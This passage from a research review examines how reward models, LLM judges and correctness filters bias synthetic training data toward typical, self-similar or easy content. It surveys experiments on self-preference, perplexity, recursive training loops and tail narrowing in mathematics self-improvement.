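These coefficients apply to the average log-probability per token, so they can't be used directly as α in the p^(1+α) formula from the theory section, which uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 200 tokens each, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average equals 0.57/200, or about 0.003, on the total. The bias still matters because the totals differ so much. The published odds imply a standard deviation of about 0.62 per token in the matched pairs, or more than 120 over 200 tokens, and a difference of that size adds about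 0.35 to the reward.

Suppose a filter's scorer has a bias of this size, and the candidates' typicality is normally distributed, varies as much as it did among the HelpSteer answers, and is unrelated to quality. By a rough calculation, one pass of soft selection from many candidates would raise the average typicality by a quarter of a standard deviation. The share of answers less typical than the original average would fall from 50 to about 40 per cent, and five passes with the same scorer would reduce it to about 11 per cent. Candidates from a single generator probably vary less than the HelpSteer answers, which would weaken the effect.

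The estimate of α may reflect more than typicality. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and clear writing is often easier to predict. The regression also has no term for length. Later tokens in a long answer tend to be easier to predict because more context precedes them, so a preference for long answers could look like a preference for typical ones.

*Verbalized Sampling* also reports a broader check with five smaller base models and four preference data sets. It measures how often a base model gave the higher probability to the answer that annotators preferred, which would be 50 per cent by chance. The rate was 52 to 56 per cent for a set of human-rated summaries and 56 to 62 per cent for the other three sets, one of which used GPT-4 as the annotator. The check did not control for correctness, so part of the agreement may come from better answers being more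 probable.

### From ratings to reward models

A reward model trained on such ratings should learn the same preference. If people choose the more typical of two equally good answers with odds of 1.42 to 1, the best-fitting reward for the typical answer is higher by log 1.42, or 0.35. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't shrink the gap. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also says that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve typicality bias. Its own experiments concern ordinary fine-tuning on example texts, which did not always reduce diversity. With some combinations of model and data set, the output was more varied than the target data.

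Zhang and colleagues estimated α from annotators' choices, not from a trained reward model's scores, so we can only infer that reward models share the annotators' preference for typical text. A reward model could learn the preference only partly. It could also exaggerate it, since developers usually build reward models from language models, which already represent how predictable a text is.

### Judges and perplexity

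Studies of judges usually measure typicality by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A text with a perplexity of 4 is as hard to predict, on average, as if each token were picked at random from four equally likely options. Low perplexity therefore means that a text is typical relative to the model used to compute it.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025), an early study, tested eight chat models from 2023 and 2024 as judges. They compared pairs of answers, in both orders, from a set of 33,000 dialogues on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to their own questions. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5 per cent of cases when they preferred its answer to another model's, but in only 42.5 per cent when they preferred the other answer. Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b showed smaller gaps in the same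 direction, and three weaker models slightly undervalued their own answers.

Real differences in quality could explain the gap for GPT-4, because people preferred its answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 decided pairs. Suppose GPT-4's answer was truly better in 95 per cent of pairs and people chose wrongly 10 per cent of the time. Most votes against GPT-4 would then be mistakes, so a perfect, unbiased judge would agree with only 32 per cent of them, compared with 99 per cent of the votes for GPT-4. That gap is larger than the one observed.

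The second part of Wataoka and colleagues' study deals with this problem better because it groups pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity, then compares how often the judge and the human voters chose the first answer in each group. Four of six judges favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, those four chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers, which suggests that predictability mattered more than authorship. In additional tests, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did.

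Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, however. Their explanation therefore remained untested for the judge with the largest gap.

### Familiarity, self-recognition or quality

The cause matters for synthetic data because it determines how the bias affects selection. A fixed bonus for a judge's own writing makes no difference when all candidates come from one generator, since every candidate gets the same bonus. It narrows the data only when the developer pools candidates from several generators, because the judge's own model or family then wins too often. A bonus that rises with predictability narrows the data in both cases.

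Judges sometimes favour their own answers because those answers are better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared each judge's verdicts with the majority verdict of three other models. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3 per cent of the time, whereas Llama split evenly between the two. The panel preferred Qwen's answers 54.5 per cent of the time, so Qwen had slightly underrated them. Smaller Qwen2.5 judges overrated their own answers against the same opponent, by 41.7 percentage points for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter model. The panel is an imperfect standard, since it agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 test pairs.

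*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favor answers from their whole model family, rather than only their own. Judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families gave 9,312 verdicts, comparing answers from all four families in every combination. A simple comparison of how each judge treated its own family and the others suggested a bias of 16 percentage points for Qwen and almost none for Yi. But Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, so this comparison didn't separate bias from answer quality.

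Awuni and colleagues therefore compared how different judges rated the same answers. Gemma's answers, for example, received 54.3 per cent support from the Gemma judge and an average of 45.9 per cent from the other three. The advantage of having a judge from the same family was 8.4 percentage points for Gemma, 7.6 for both Qwen and Yi, and 3.4 for Llama. Controlling for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs did not reduce this advantage.

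Judges found answers from their own family much easier to predict, with a typical perplexity of about 2, compared with 4 for other families. Adding this measure to the regression reduced the family coefficient by 61 per cent, from 0.299 to 0.116, and predictability still strongly predicted the verdict. Awuni and colleagues warn against reading the 61 per cent as the share of the family effect caused by familiarity, because shared training data could make an answer both easier to predict and better by the judge's standards. They also measured predictability only over the first 400 characters of each answer.

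Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found evidence that familiarity does not fully explain self-preference. Their 12 judges, which included newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, marked answers against yes-or-no criteria. To measure bias, they took the share of failed criteria that a judge wrongly marked as passed in its own answers and divided it by the average share for answers from unrelated model families, so 1 means no self-preference. IFEval tests simple instructions such as avoiding commas, LiveCodeBench tests programs, and HealthBench tests medical conversations against partly subjective criteria.

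The table shows the ratios for nine open-weight judges. The first column covers only the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity for each judge. The other columns split each judge's own answers by whether it identified them as its own when asked.

| Test | Lowest-perplexity quarter | Identified as own | Not identified as own |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
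| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |

If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the ratio would be 1 among answers of similar perplexity, but it was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench. This evidence against familiarity as the full explanation is limited, because perplexity still varies within each quarter of the answers, and a judge's own answers probably lie towards the lower end. The HealthBench figure of 1.03 is even less informative, because the nine judges' overall ratios on that test average about 0.99, leaving almost no self-preference to explain. The quarters with higher perplexity contained too few of the judges' own answers for reliable estimates.

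The self-recognition results are clearer on LiveCodeBench, where judges were lenient towards code they identified as their own and strict towards other code. But a model may identify its own writing because the text is easy to predict, in which case recognition and familiarity measure the same thing.

Differences in real quality may also explain part of the largest result. When code failed a test, GPT-5 wrongly judged that it had passed 38 per cent of the time for its own code and 2 per cent of the time for code from unrelated models, a ratio of about 20. A strong model's mistakes are harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues repeated the comparison among answers of similar difficulty. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty bands they highlight, but fell to zero in the easiest. For GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, the ratio dropped from 6 to 1.1 in the hardest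 band, so difficulty accounted for much of its apparent bias there. The perplexity analysis requires access to a model's internals, so it left out GPT-5. The same limitation affected the work on GPT-4.

Translation also changes the wording of a text while keeping its meaning roughly constant. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gave seven judges a correct and an incorrect answer to exam questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 languages. When only one answer was in English, most judges favoured it if the question was also in English. With questions in other languages, Aya Expanse still almost always favoured English answers, whereas M-Prometheus, a judge trained on several languages, almost always favoured answers in the language of the question.

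For M-Prometheus, the correlation between preference and the difference in log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which corresponds to 9 to 16 per cent of the variance. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was also more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. Perplexity is hard to compare across languages, because models split some languages into more and shorter tokens, but Zhou and colleagues' results make it unlikely that predictability alone explains the preference for English. A developer who pools answers in several languages and filters them with such a judge could lose some of the smaller languages even after correcting for perplexity.

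The studies give reasonable support to the claim that judges prefer predictable text, although none isolates this preference from other factors. The evidence is strongest for open chat models, where researchers can measure perplexity directly. In practice, inconsistent verdicts also weaken the bias. In the panel of Awuni and colleagues, 55 per cent of the verdicts changed when the two answers switched places, and they estimate that the Gemma judge chose whichever answer came first about 88 per cent of the time. A filter that showed this judge each pair only once, in random order, would do little better than random selection, so it would barely improve quality or reduce diversity.

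### Length and format

Scorers can also narrow a data set's style by rewarding longer answers or a particular layout. *Verbalized Sampling* lists length and style among the known biases of reward models and cites two kinds of correction from 2024 and 2025, adjusting the scores after training and calibrating reward models against Chatbot Arena's public rankings. None of the studies of judges described here tested a dedicated reward model, so they are only indirect evidence of how strong these preferences are in current reward models.

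Length affects judges' self-preference on some tasks. Pombal and colleagues found that the self-preference ratio on LiveCodeBench rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own answers to 5.32 for the longest. On HealthBench it rose only from 0.96 to 1.10, and on IFEval there was no clear trend. They suggest that long answers are harder to check, so the result may not reflect a preference for length itself. The family preference that Awuni and colleagues found remained after they controlled for length.

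Style has a more direct effect. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same attractive style. Before the rewriting, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B overrated its own answers by 18.7 percentage points against those of its 70-billion-parameter counterpart. Afterwards, it overrated them by 7.2 points, and the larger model's bias fell from 3.3 to 1.4 points, so much of the bias came from presentation. The difference in style can be small. In an example from Wataoka and colleagues, GPT-4 was asked to list blue items and first explained that it couldn't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5-Turbo went straight to the list. People preferred the direct answer, but GPT-4 as a judge preferred its own.

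A preference for length can work against the typicality bonus described in the theory section. Each added token multiplies the whole answer's probability by a number below 1, so long answers are usually less probable overall, even when each token is easy to predict. A scorer that favours long answers with predictable wording would therefore discard short, common replies and keep elaborate ones in a familiar style. Whole-answer probability would not show this narrowing of style, which is one reason to report length and format separately.

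A scorer's preference for one format can make that format much more common in the filtered data. Suppose 30 per cent of a generator's answers use bulleted lists, and the scorer ranks any list above any answer in prose. Best-of-10 would then keep a list for 97 per cent of prompts, because only 3 per cent of the sets of ten answers would contain no list. Real preferences are weaker, so the effect would be smaller.

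### When typical text is better

Typical text is sometimes better. Garbled sentences and irrelevant replies are often improbable, and a filter that removes them lowers measured diversity without losing anything useful. Distinguishing this from bias requires information about quality from outside the scorer, because the scores alone can look the same in both cases. For example, if true quality rises by 0.5 for each unit of log-probability, an unbiased scorer keeps the same answers that a biased scorer with α = 0.5 would keep if all answers were equally good.

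Researchers most often use human verdicts as the standard of quality, but people may also favour typical text. If the HelpSteer result holds more widely, the comparison by Wataoka and colleagues measures only how much more LLM judges favour predictable text than people do, so it underestimates the judges' total bias. For mathematics and code, a verifier gives a more independent standard. A researcher could take only the correct solutions to a problem and test whether the scorer still ranks the more probable ones higher. Correct solutions can still differ in clarity, so this test reduces the influence of quality differences but doesn't eliminate it.

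Awuni and colleagues propose a more direct experiment that changes how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality fixed. In one version, people would write two forms of the same answer with the same facts, length and layout, but with more predictable wording in one. Readers who didn't know the purpose would confirm that the two were equally good before the scorer rated them. Using a language model to write them would risk making both forms typical of that model. The style experiment by Chen and colleagues comes close, but it changed both answers together and did not control their perplexity.

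Such an experiment would measure a bias about wording. A bias against unusual ideas is harder to establish, because people rarely agree that two stories with different plots, or two proofs with different methods, are equally good. If the conventional one is better for every prompt, an unbiased scorer will always choose it, and the data set can still end up with only one kind of plot or proof.

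## Experiments with open-ended text: training with and without the filter

A scorer's preference for typical text matters to a developer only if it also makes the trained model's output less varied. The direct way to test this is to train one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, then compare what they write. Prose, dialogue and instructions have no answer key for checking whether a discarded text was bad or good but unusual. Researchers therefore measure how diverse the trained model's output is, or how well the model performs on other tests.

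### A filter for acceptable English

Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, using OPT-350M, a 350-million-parameter language model. They fine-tuned it on human-written text and had it write a new training set with the same number of examples. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on that set, and continued this way for six generations. The tasks were to write news summaries, scientific abstracts, and stories based on a short premise.

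Human-written stories had a distinct-3 score of 70.6 per cent. Without a filter, the score was 44.2 per cent for the first generation and 38.6 per cent for the sixth. Most of the loss had already occurred in the first generation, which trained only on human stories. The small model and the sampling settings, which favoured probable words, probably explain this initial drop. Five rounds of training on synthetic stories lowered the score by another 5.6 points.

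For stories, Guo and colleagues also ran the loop with a filter. A classifier scored each text for linguistic acceptability, and they discarded the lowest-scoring 20 per cent before each round of training. Diversity of wording and sentence structure fell considerably faster with the filter than without it. They attribute this to quality filters' tendency to favour common, less inventive text, which fits the typicality bias found in human ratings and judges, but they report no analysis of the discarded stories that would confirm it. They present the filtered result only as a curve, for one task and one small model.

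### Filtering and the size of the data set

The filter in that experiment also made the training set smaller. The full set had 272,600 stories, and Guo and colleagues don't mention replacing the discarded ones, so the filtered run apparently used about 218,000 per generation. A smaller set can reduce diversity even if the filter discards stories at random. A kind of story that makes up one in 100,000 has about a 7 per cent chance of being absent from the full set and 11 per cent from the smaller one. With the same number of passes through the data, the model also gets a fifth fewer training steps. The curve therefore reflects both which stories the filter removed and the smaller amount of data.

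The same problem affects their test of adding fresh human data, which slowed the decline only slightly. They reserved 40 per cent of the original examples for generating synthetic stories and added a new 10 per cent of human stories in each round. By that description, the mixed training set was about half the size of the unfiltered one, which could have hidden part of the benefit of the human data.

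A diversity filter can also look harmful because it shrinks the dataset. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) tests a method that rejects new ideas too similar to those already accepted. In the education domain, a strict similarity threshold of 0.85 left only 197 examples for training a text classifier. Loosening the threshold to 0.90 restored performance, and the paper attributes the earlier weak performance to the small training set. This explanation is plausible, but the looser threshold changed the diversity of the data as well as the quantity.

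A fair test trains each model on the same number of examples, either by generating extra candidates to replace the rejected ones or by comparing the filtered set with a random subset of the same size. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) equalises the number of examples left after each of its filters, and *SPARQ* (2025) uses random subsets of equal size as a baseline in mathematics. Even with equal counts, a filter that tends to keep long texts gives the model more words to learn from.

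### Filters compared at equal size

In *No Model Required*, Mitchell (2026) compared several filters that each kept the same number of texts. In each of six generations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 80 long texts, two on each of 40 topics, in encyclopedic, creative, scientific and conversational styles. Mitchell kept 40 of them, ten per style, and continued fine-tuning the model on those.

One run selected texts at random. A second kept the texts for which the model's next-word predictions were most uncertain on average, roughly the opposite of a preference for typical text. A third used no model at all and ranked texts by an estimate of their entropy rate:

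entropy rate = log₂ n / (average of Λᵢ)

Here n is the number of words in the text, and Λᵢ is the length of the shortest phrase starting at word i that has not occurred earlier in the text. A repetitive 1,500-word text in which these phrases average 10 words scores about 1.1 bits per word. If they average 3 words, the text scores 3.5.

By the sixth generation, texts averaged 0.79 bits per word in the run with random selection and 1.43 in the run with selection by entropy rate. The entropy-rate run also had 42 per cent more distinct three-word sequences, a 30 per cent larger vocabulary and 19 per cent less repetition of four-word sequences. Selecting by the model's uncertainty changed these three measures by only 3 to 7 per cent, which could be chance. After one round of fine-tuning, the model was almost equally uncertain about every text, so ranking by uncertainty was close to random selection.

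The experiment shows that a filter can increase diversity with the number of examples held constant, depending on what it scores. However, Mitchell's significance tests use the 80 final texts as the sample, and each selection rule had only one chain of training with this model. The tests therefore don't measure how much the result would vary if the whole chain were repeated. A replication with a 3-billion-parameter model gave the same ranking of the three rules by entropy rate.

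Another possible cause is the number of words in the training data. Before training, Mitchell cut each selected text where it began to repeat four-word sequences, so texts with a high entropy rate probably kept more of their words. But another run, which selected texts for low repetition of four-word sequences, should have had the same advantage. Its output was no more diverse than with random selection. A filter that kept the texts hardest to compress with gzip, a standard compression program, increased the number of distinct three-word sequences by 17 per cent.

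These gains are in variety within each text and don't establish that the 80 texts differed more from each other. An embedding-based comparison found almost no difference between the runs. Selection by entropy rate also didn't protect the model's general abilities. Accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose sensible continuations, fell from 73 per cent to about 65 per cent in all three main runs. A judge rated the final texts' coherence at only 2.2 to 2.35 out of 5, so the experiment compares loops that had already badly damaged the model's long-form writing.

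Mitchell's quota of ten texts per style also prevented any filter from removing a whole style. Without such a quota, a filter may favour some kinds of writing over others. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026), a study of model-written social media comments, found that standard filters for pre-training data favour structured, knowledge-rich text and leave social conversation under-represented.

Neither Guo and colleagues nor Mitchell used a reward model or a judge as the filter. Their results support the claim that selection can change the diversity of a model's output, but they can't show how much diversity a typical best-of-n pipeline loses.

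### Repeated phrases caused by the sampling software

The way software draws random numbers can affect results more than filtering does. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) trained models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on the models' own continuations of Wikipedia passages. When they used one random seed for a whole batch of requests, every request received the same sequence of random draws, so unrelated texts tended to use the same words at the same positions. Training then made those words more probable, and reusing the seed in the next generation favoured them again.

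With StableLM-2-1.6B, sharing a seed across requests reduced the share of unique four-word sequences from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations. With a separate seed for each request, the share stayed at 0.999. Experiments that compare filtered and unfiltered training therefore need to handle seeds the same way in both runs. Liu and Han found evidence of shared seeds in the data from one published pipeline. In one iteration, three quarters of the rows were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times each.

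This flaw probably does not explain the decline that Guo and colleagues observed in stories. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7, and Liu and Han found no rapid loss at that temperature in two models over six generations.

All of Liu and Han's runs used the same quality filter, which kept 2,100 of 4,200 texts in each round. Seven models lost diversity rapidly with the reused seed, but with separate seeds their shares of unique four-word sequences stayed at or above 0.98 through the third generation. Diversity of wording can therefore stay nearly constant over a few rounds even when a filter discards half the candidates. Since there was no unfiltered run for comparison, the filter may have caused a small loss or prevented one.

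### Varying diversity directly

Another approach is to create training sets of equal size that differ in diversity. This tests whether a loss of diversity would harm the next model, whatever caused the loss.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, built training sets at seven levels of diversity for each of two fine-tuning tasks. For questions about long documents, they reduced diversity by replacing some generated questions with rewordings of others. For short stories, they varied the number of topics given to the generator. Each question set contained 32,291 question-and-answer pairs, and each story set contained 30,000 stories. They measured diversity with distinct-5 and fine-tuned models with 124 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They compared the models by test loss, which is lower when a model better predicts human-written test examples.

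In the main comparison, test loss generally fell as diversity rose. But no generated set did as well as human data, even in the story task, where the generated stories could be more diverse than the human ones. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, meaning systematic differences between the generated and human stories, such as in length. The KL divergence between the two was 2.45 at the lowest level of diversity and 3.02 at the highest. For questions and answers, it never exceeded about 0.01. Adding topics to the story data therefore made it both more diverse and less like human writing, so the experiment can't fully separate the two effects.

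More diversity stopped helping in some of the question-and-answer tests. When Zhu and colleagues varied the size of the data set, the 124-million-parameter model did worse as diversity increased, and the 1-billion-parameter model improved at first and then declined. They suggest that small models have trouble with long documents and that varied questions are harder for them to learn. In another test, they added generated examples to 2,204 human-written ones. The less diverse additions helped more, particularly for the 1-billion-parameter model.

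These tests closely resemble the human data that the generated sets were modeled on. According to the review by Havrilla and colleagues, diversity matters most on tests that differ from the training data, so loss on these tests may understate the value of diversity.

Chen, Waheed and colleagues (2024), in *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data*, studied pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. They combined 34 billion tokens of real text and code with synthetic text, mostly written by GPT-4o, and trained models with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They measured the models' average accuracy on common-sense and science questions, before and after fine-tuning on instructions.

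To measure diversity, they had a language model sort random groups of ten texts into clusters. The score for a group is the number of clusters divided by the average number of texts per cluster. Ten texts in five clusters of two score 2.5, and ten unrelated texts score 10. They averaged the scores of 5,000 groups.

In one experiment, GPT-4o wrote 10, 20 or 30 texts on each of 100,000 or 300,000 topics. More topics usually gave a higher diversity score and better accuracy. More texts per topic helped at first, but the benefit levelled off or reversed.

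Chen and colleagues drew 4.5 billion training tokens from every synthetic set, though the sets ranged from 0.58 billion to 4.43 billion unique tokens. Training therefore used the smallest set almost eight times and the largest about once. Part of the benefit of more topics could come from more unique text, but this can't explain the reversal, because 30 texts per topic provide more unique text than 20.

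Three of the sets were generated with different prompts but were closer in size, with 12.3 to 12.9 billion unique tokens each, and each received a weight of 20 billion. The first prompt varied the writing style, the second varied both the style and the intended reader, and the third also asked GPT-4o to combine several topics. The second set had the highest diversity score and gave the best performance. Asking for combinations of topics lowered the diversity score, possibly because it made the texts more redundant. Changing the intended reader may also have improved the quality of individual texts, so diversity isn't the only possible cause of the gain.

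Across all the sets, the smaller model's accuracy after pre-training levelled off at high diversity, but its accuracy after fine-tuning kept improving. The larger model benefited more from added diversity. A developer who tested only a small model straight after pre-training could therefore underestimate the harm from a filter that reduces diversity.

Quality and diversity need not have opposite effects. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) ran 1,600 training loops that started from 800 groups of human-written posts and Wikipedia paragraphs. Each loop lasted 20 generations and used models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One eighth or one quarter of the new data in each generation was synthetic. A language model rated the quality of the texts.

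In a regression over all the loops, higher quality ratings for the human data were associated with smaller losses of semantic diversity. More varied wording in the human data was associated with larger losses of both semantic diversity and quality, while more varied meaning was associated with smaller losses of quality.

These results don't imply that filtering with a judge would preserve diversity. Kovač and colleagues compared groups of human texts that differed in many ways, and they measured each loss relative to the first generation. A filter could make the first generation much less diverse, leaving little diversity to lose later. Their findings do suggest that variety of wording is a poor substitute for variety of meaning when a developer chooses which data to keep.

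### Wording, syntax and meaning

In the unfiltered runs of Guo and colleagues, these kinds of diversity changed differently. Their syntactic measure compares the grammatical structure of sentences, and their semantic measure is the mean pairwise distance between embeddings. All values are percentages, and higher values mean more diversity.

| Task | Measure | Human text | First generation | Sixth generation |
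|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Distinct-3 | 81.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
| | Syntactic | 3.17 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| | Semantic | 46.6 | 47.2 | 46.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | Distinct-3 | 75.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 |
| | Syntactic | 4.52 | 3.80 | 4.10 |
| | Semantic | 40.4 | 39.4 | 37.1 |
| Stories | Distinct-3 | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
| | Syntactic | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |
| | Semantic | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |

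Guo and colleagues conclude that diversity declined fastest in stories, the most creative task. This is true of syntax: measured syntactic diversity in stories fell by more than half between the first and sixth generations. But distinct-3 fell by 13 per cent in stories over the same period, compared with 28 per cent in news summaries and 39 per cent in abstracts. The abstracts also came to include many web links, because the model learned that real abstracts often contain one and then repeated the pattern unnaturally.

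Of the three, the loss of varied wording across a whole set of texts is the best supported, since it appeared in every task. Variety within a short passage can rise even as variety across the set falls. Liu (2026) ran eleven generations of unfiltered training with five models of 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*. In the smallest, GPT-2, the share of different words within 100-word passages rose by 10 per cent, and connectives such as "however" and "moreover" more than doubled in frequency, while question marks fell by 92 per cent and passive constructions by 56 per cent. A filter that rewarded varied vocabulary within each text could therefore miss that sentence structure had become much less varied.

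Liu proposes that constructions disappear faster when they require more nested grammatical relations. Across the five models, the rate of decline had a rank correlation of 0.54 with this grammatical depth, compared with 0.23 with a construction's original frequency. GPT-2 showed clear exceptions. Exclamation marks almost vanished although they need no special grammar, and adverbial clauses became slightly more common. Liu also identified several constructions by punctuation or simple word patterns. The evidence that small models lose some syntactic diversity is fairly good, but the evidence that grammatical depth explains the loss is weaker. Only Guo and colleagues' filtered story run links a filter to a faster loss of syntactic diversity.

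The evidence is weakest for semantic diversity, which stayed roughly stable in Guo and colleagues' experiments, including the run with the filter. However, mean pairwise distance changes little when a large collection loses rare plots or arguments, so stable scores don't rule out such a loss. The texts also became less coherent, and unrelated sentences can keep embeddings far apart without adding useful ideas.

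Measures of wording have a similar weakness. In Liu and Han's experiments with separate seeds, Granite-3.3-2B produced meaningless strings of words in the second generation and loops of brackets and punctuation in the third. The share of unique four-word sequences in its output still stayed close to 1. Researchers therefore need to check coherence as well as diversity when they compare filtered and unfiltered training.

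## Experiments in mathematics and code, where answers can be checked

In mathematics and code, a verifier checks answers without regard to style, so it doesn't have the bias toward typical wording that researchers found in human raters and language-model judges. Filtering with a verifier can still make a data set less diverse, because problems that the generator solves more often contribute more training examples.

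### Why a correctness check favours easy problems

Suppose a generator solves a problem with probability s, and a developer samples k solutions and keeps every correct one. The expected number of kept solutions is ks, and the chance of keeping none is (1 − s)^k. The table shows the results for eight samples per problem.

| | Easy problem, s = 0.9 | Hard problem, s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of kept solutions | 7.2 | 0.4 |
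| Chance that the problem drops out | 1 in 100 million | 66% |

If a data set starts with equal numbers of these easy and hard problems, the easy ones supply 95 per cent of the kept solutions. The effective number of problem types falls from 2 to about 1.23.

Keeping only one correct solution per problem reduces the imbalance, but hard problems still make up only a quarter of the data, because two-thirds of them have no correct solution. A developer would need to sample 59 solutions to a hard problem to have a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one that is correct.

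Rare methods can disappear in the same way, because a small sample may miss them. If an unusual method accounts for 5 per cent of the correct solutions to the easy problem, there is a 69 per cent chance that none of the eight samples is a correct solution by that method.

### Tail narrowing in self-improvement

Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, looked for this imbalance in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on human-written solutions to mathematics problems. In each later round, the latest version of the model wrote several solutions to every training problem. They discarded the solutions with wrong final answers and fine-tuned the original base model on the rest.

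Ding and colleagues compared the self-generated data with the human-written data. On MATH, a set of competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5, the self-generated data contained a smaller share of difficult problems. Its solutions were also shorter, most often around 200 tokens, and had lower perplexity under Llama3-8B. They call this loss of rare and difficult material tail narrowing.

The change in difficulty is the clearest evidence that the filter had an effect, because every problem got the same number of attempts. The changes in length and perplexity could have occurred without a filter, since they come from comparing human writing with model writing.

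Further experiments on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, suggest that the missing problems, those with no correct sample, matter. With only one or two samples per problem, three of the four models were less accurate than after training on the human solutions alone. With more samples, accuracy rose mainly in the first round of self-improvement and stopped rising after the third. Adding a human-written solution for every missing problem raised accuracy however many samples were used. Part of that gain may come from the human writing itself rather than the better balance of problems.

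These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are much weaker than current reasoning models. A stronger generator would solve most school problems nearly every time, so its tail would consist of harder problems, and the same arithmetic would apply to them.

### Guided sampling and brute force

The simplest remedy is to sample more solutions to the hard problems, which Ding and colleagues call brute-force sampling. They proposed giving the model hints instead. If fewer than half of a problem's eight samples were correct, they sampled up to eight more solutions with a hint.

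The experiments tested four kinds of hint. The first gave the known answer, and the second gave the full human solution. For the third, a larger model, Llama3-70B-Instruct, wrote feedback on a failed attempt. The fourth, called state reset, revealed the human solution step by step after failed attempts and left the model to finish it.

The table gives the results for Llama3-8B. Coverage is the share of training problems for which the model found at least one correct solution. Held-in accuracy is the average on three tests whose training problems were part of the loop, and held-out accuracy is the average on three other mathematics tests.

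| Method | Samples | Coverage | Held-in accuracy | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions only | – | – | 37.3% | 38.7% |
| 8 samples per problem | 0.24 million | 68.6% | 36.9% | 39.1% |
| Brute force, up to 64 | 0.85 million | 86.4% | 38.2% | 38.3% |
| Brute force, up to 128 | 1.26 million | 88.7% | 37.6% | 39.3% |
| Hint: answer | 0.31 million | 98.5% | 38.7% | 40.2% |
| Hint: full solution | 0.29 million | 99.8% | 39.1% | 41.1% |
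| Hint: feedback | 0.31 million | 97.3% | 39.3% | 41.1% |
| Hint: state reset | 0.32 million | 90.2% | 41.6% | 41.3% |

State reset used about a quarter as many samples as the larger brute-force run and was more accurate on both sets of tests. The other three models showed the same pattern, with state reset using between 23 and 33 per cent as many samples. The method also worked when the model wrote its solutions as programs, with all four kinds of hint doing better than ordinary self-improvement.

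Showing the full solution gave almost complete coverage, but the resulting model was less accurate than the one trained with state reset. A likely reason is that models given the full solution tended to skip steps when writing their own, which made their solutions less useful for training.

Coverage can also overstate how many problems a model has solved. AQuA, one of the three held-in data sets, consists of multiple-choice questions with five options. A model that guessed at random would have an 83 per cent chance of getting a question right at least once in eight attempts.

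For brute force, raising the limit from 64 to 128 samples increased coverage but lowered accuracy on MATH, from 14.4 to 9.7 per cent for Llama3-8B and from 33.1 to 25.8 per cent for DeepSeek-Math-7B. Faulty reasoning might help explain these drops. Such large drops could also mean that the training was unstable, which would make small differences between methods unreliable.

Guidance requires resources that the number of samples doesn't reflect. Three of the hints need a known answer or a human-written solution, and the feedback version needs both, plus a stronger model. A developer who has just generated a new set of problems may have none of these.

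### Models that check their own answers

When the answers aren't known, a developer can ask the model to judge its own solutions. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, studied this form of self-improvement with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. In each round, the model solved GSM8K problems and labelled its solutions correct or incorrect, and the researchers trained it on those it had labelled correct. The filter stopped improving the average accuracy of the solutions after two or three rounds at every model size.

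The experiments tracked diversity with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. Pass@k is ordinary accuracy when k is 1, but with a large k it also counts problems the model can still solve only occasionally.

Pass@1 and pass@64 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves one problem 60 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent of the time. Averaged over both problems, its pass@1 is 35 per cent and its pass@64 is almost 100 per cent. If training raises the first rate to 90 per cent and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45 per cent but pass@64 falls to 50 per cent.

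Song and colleagues observed this pattern in the 7-billion-parameter model, where pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k over successive rounds. They also found that diversity fell on MATH. They suggest that the model failed to recognise some rare correct answers and converged on wrong ones that it had approved.

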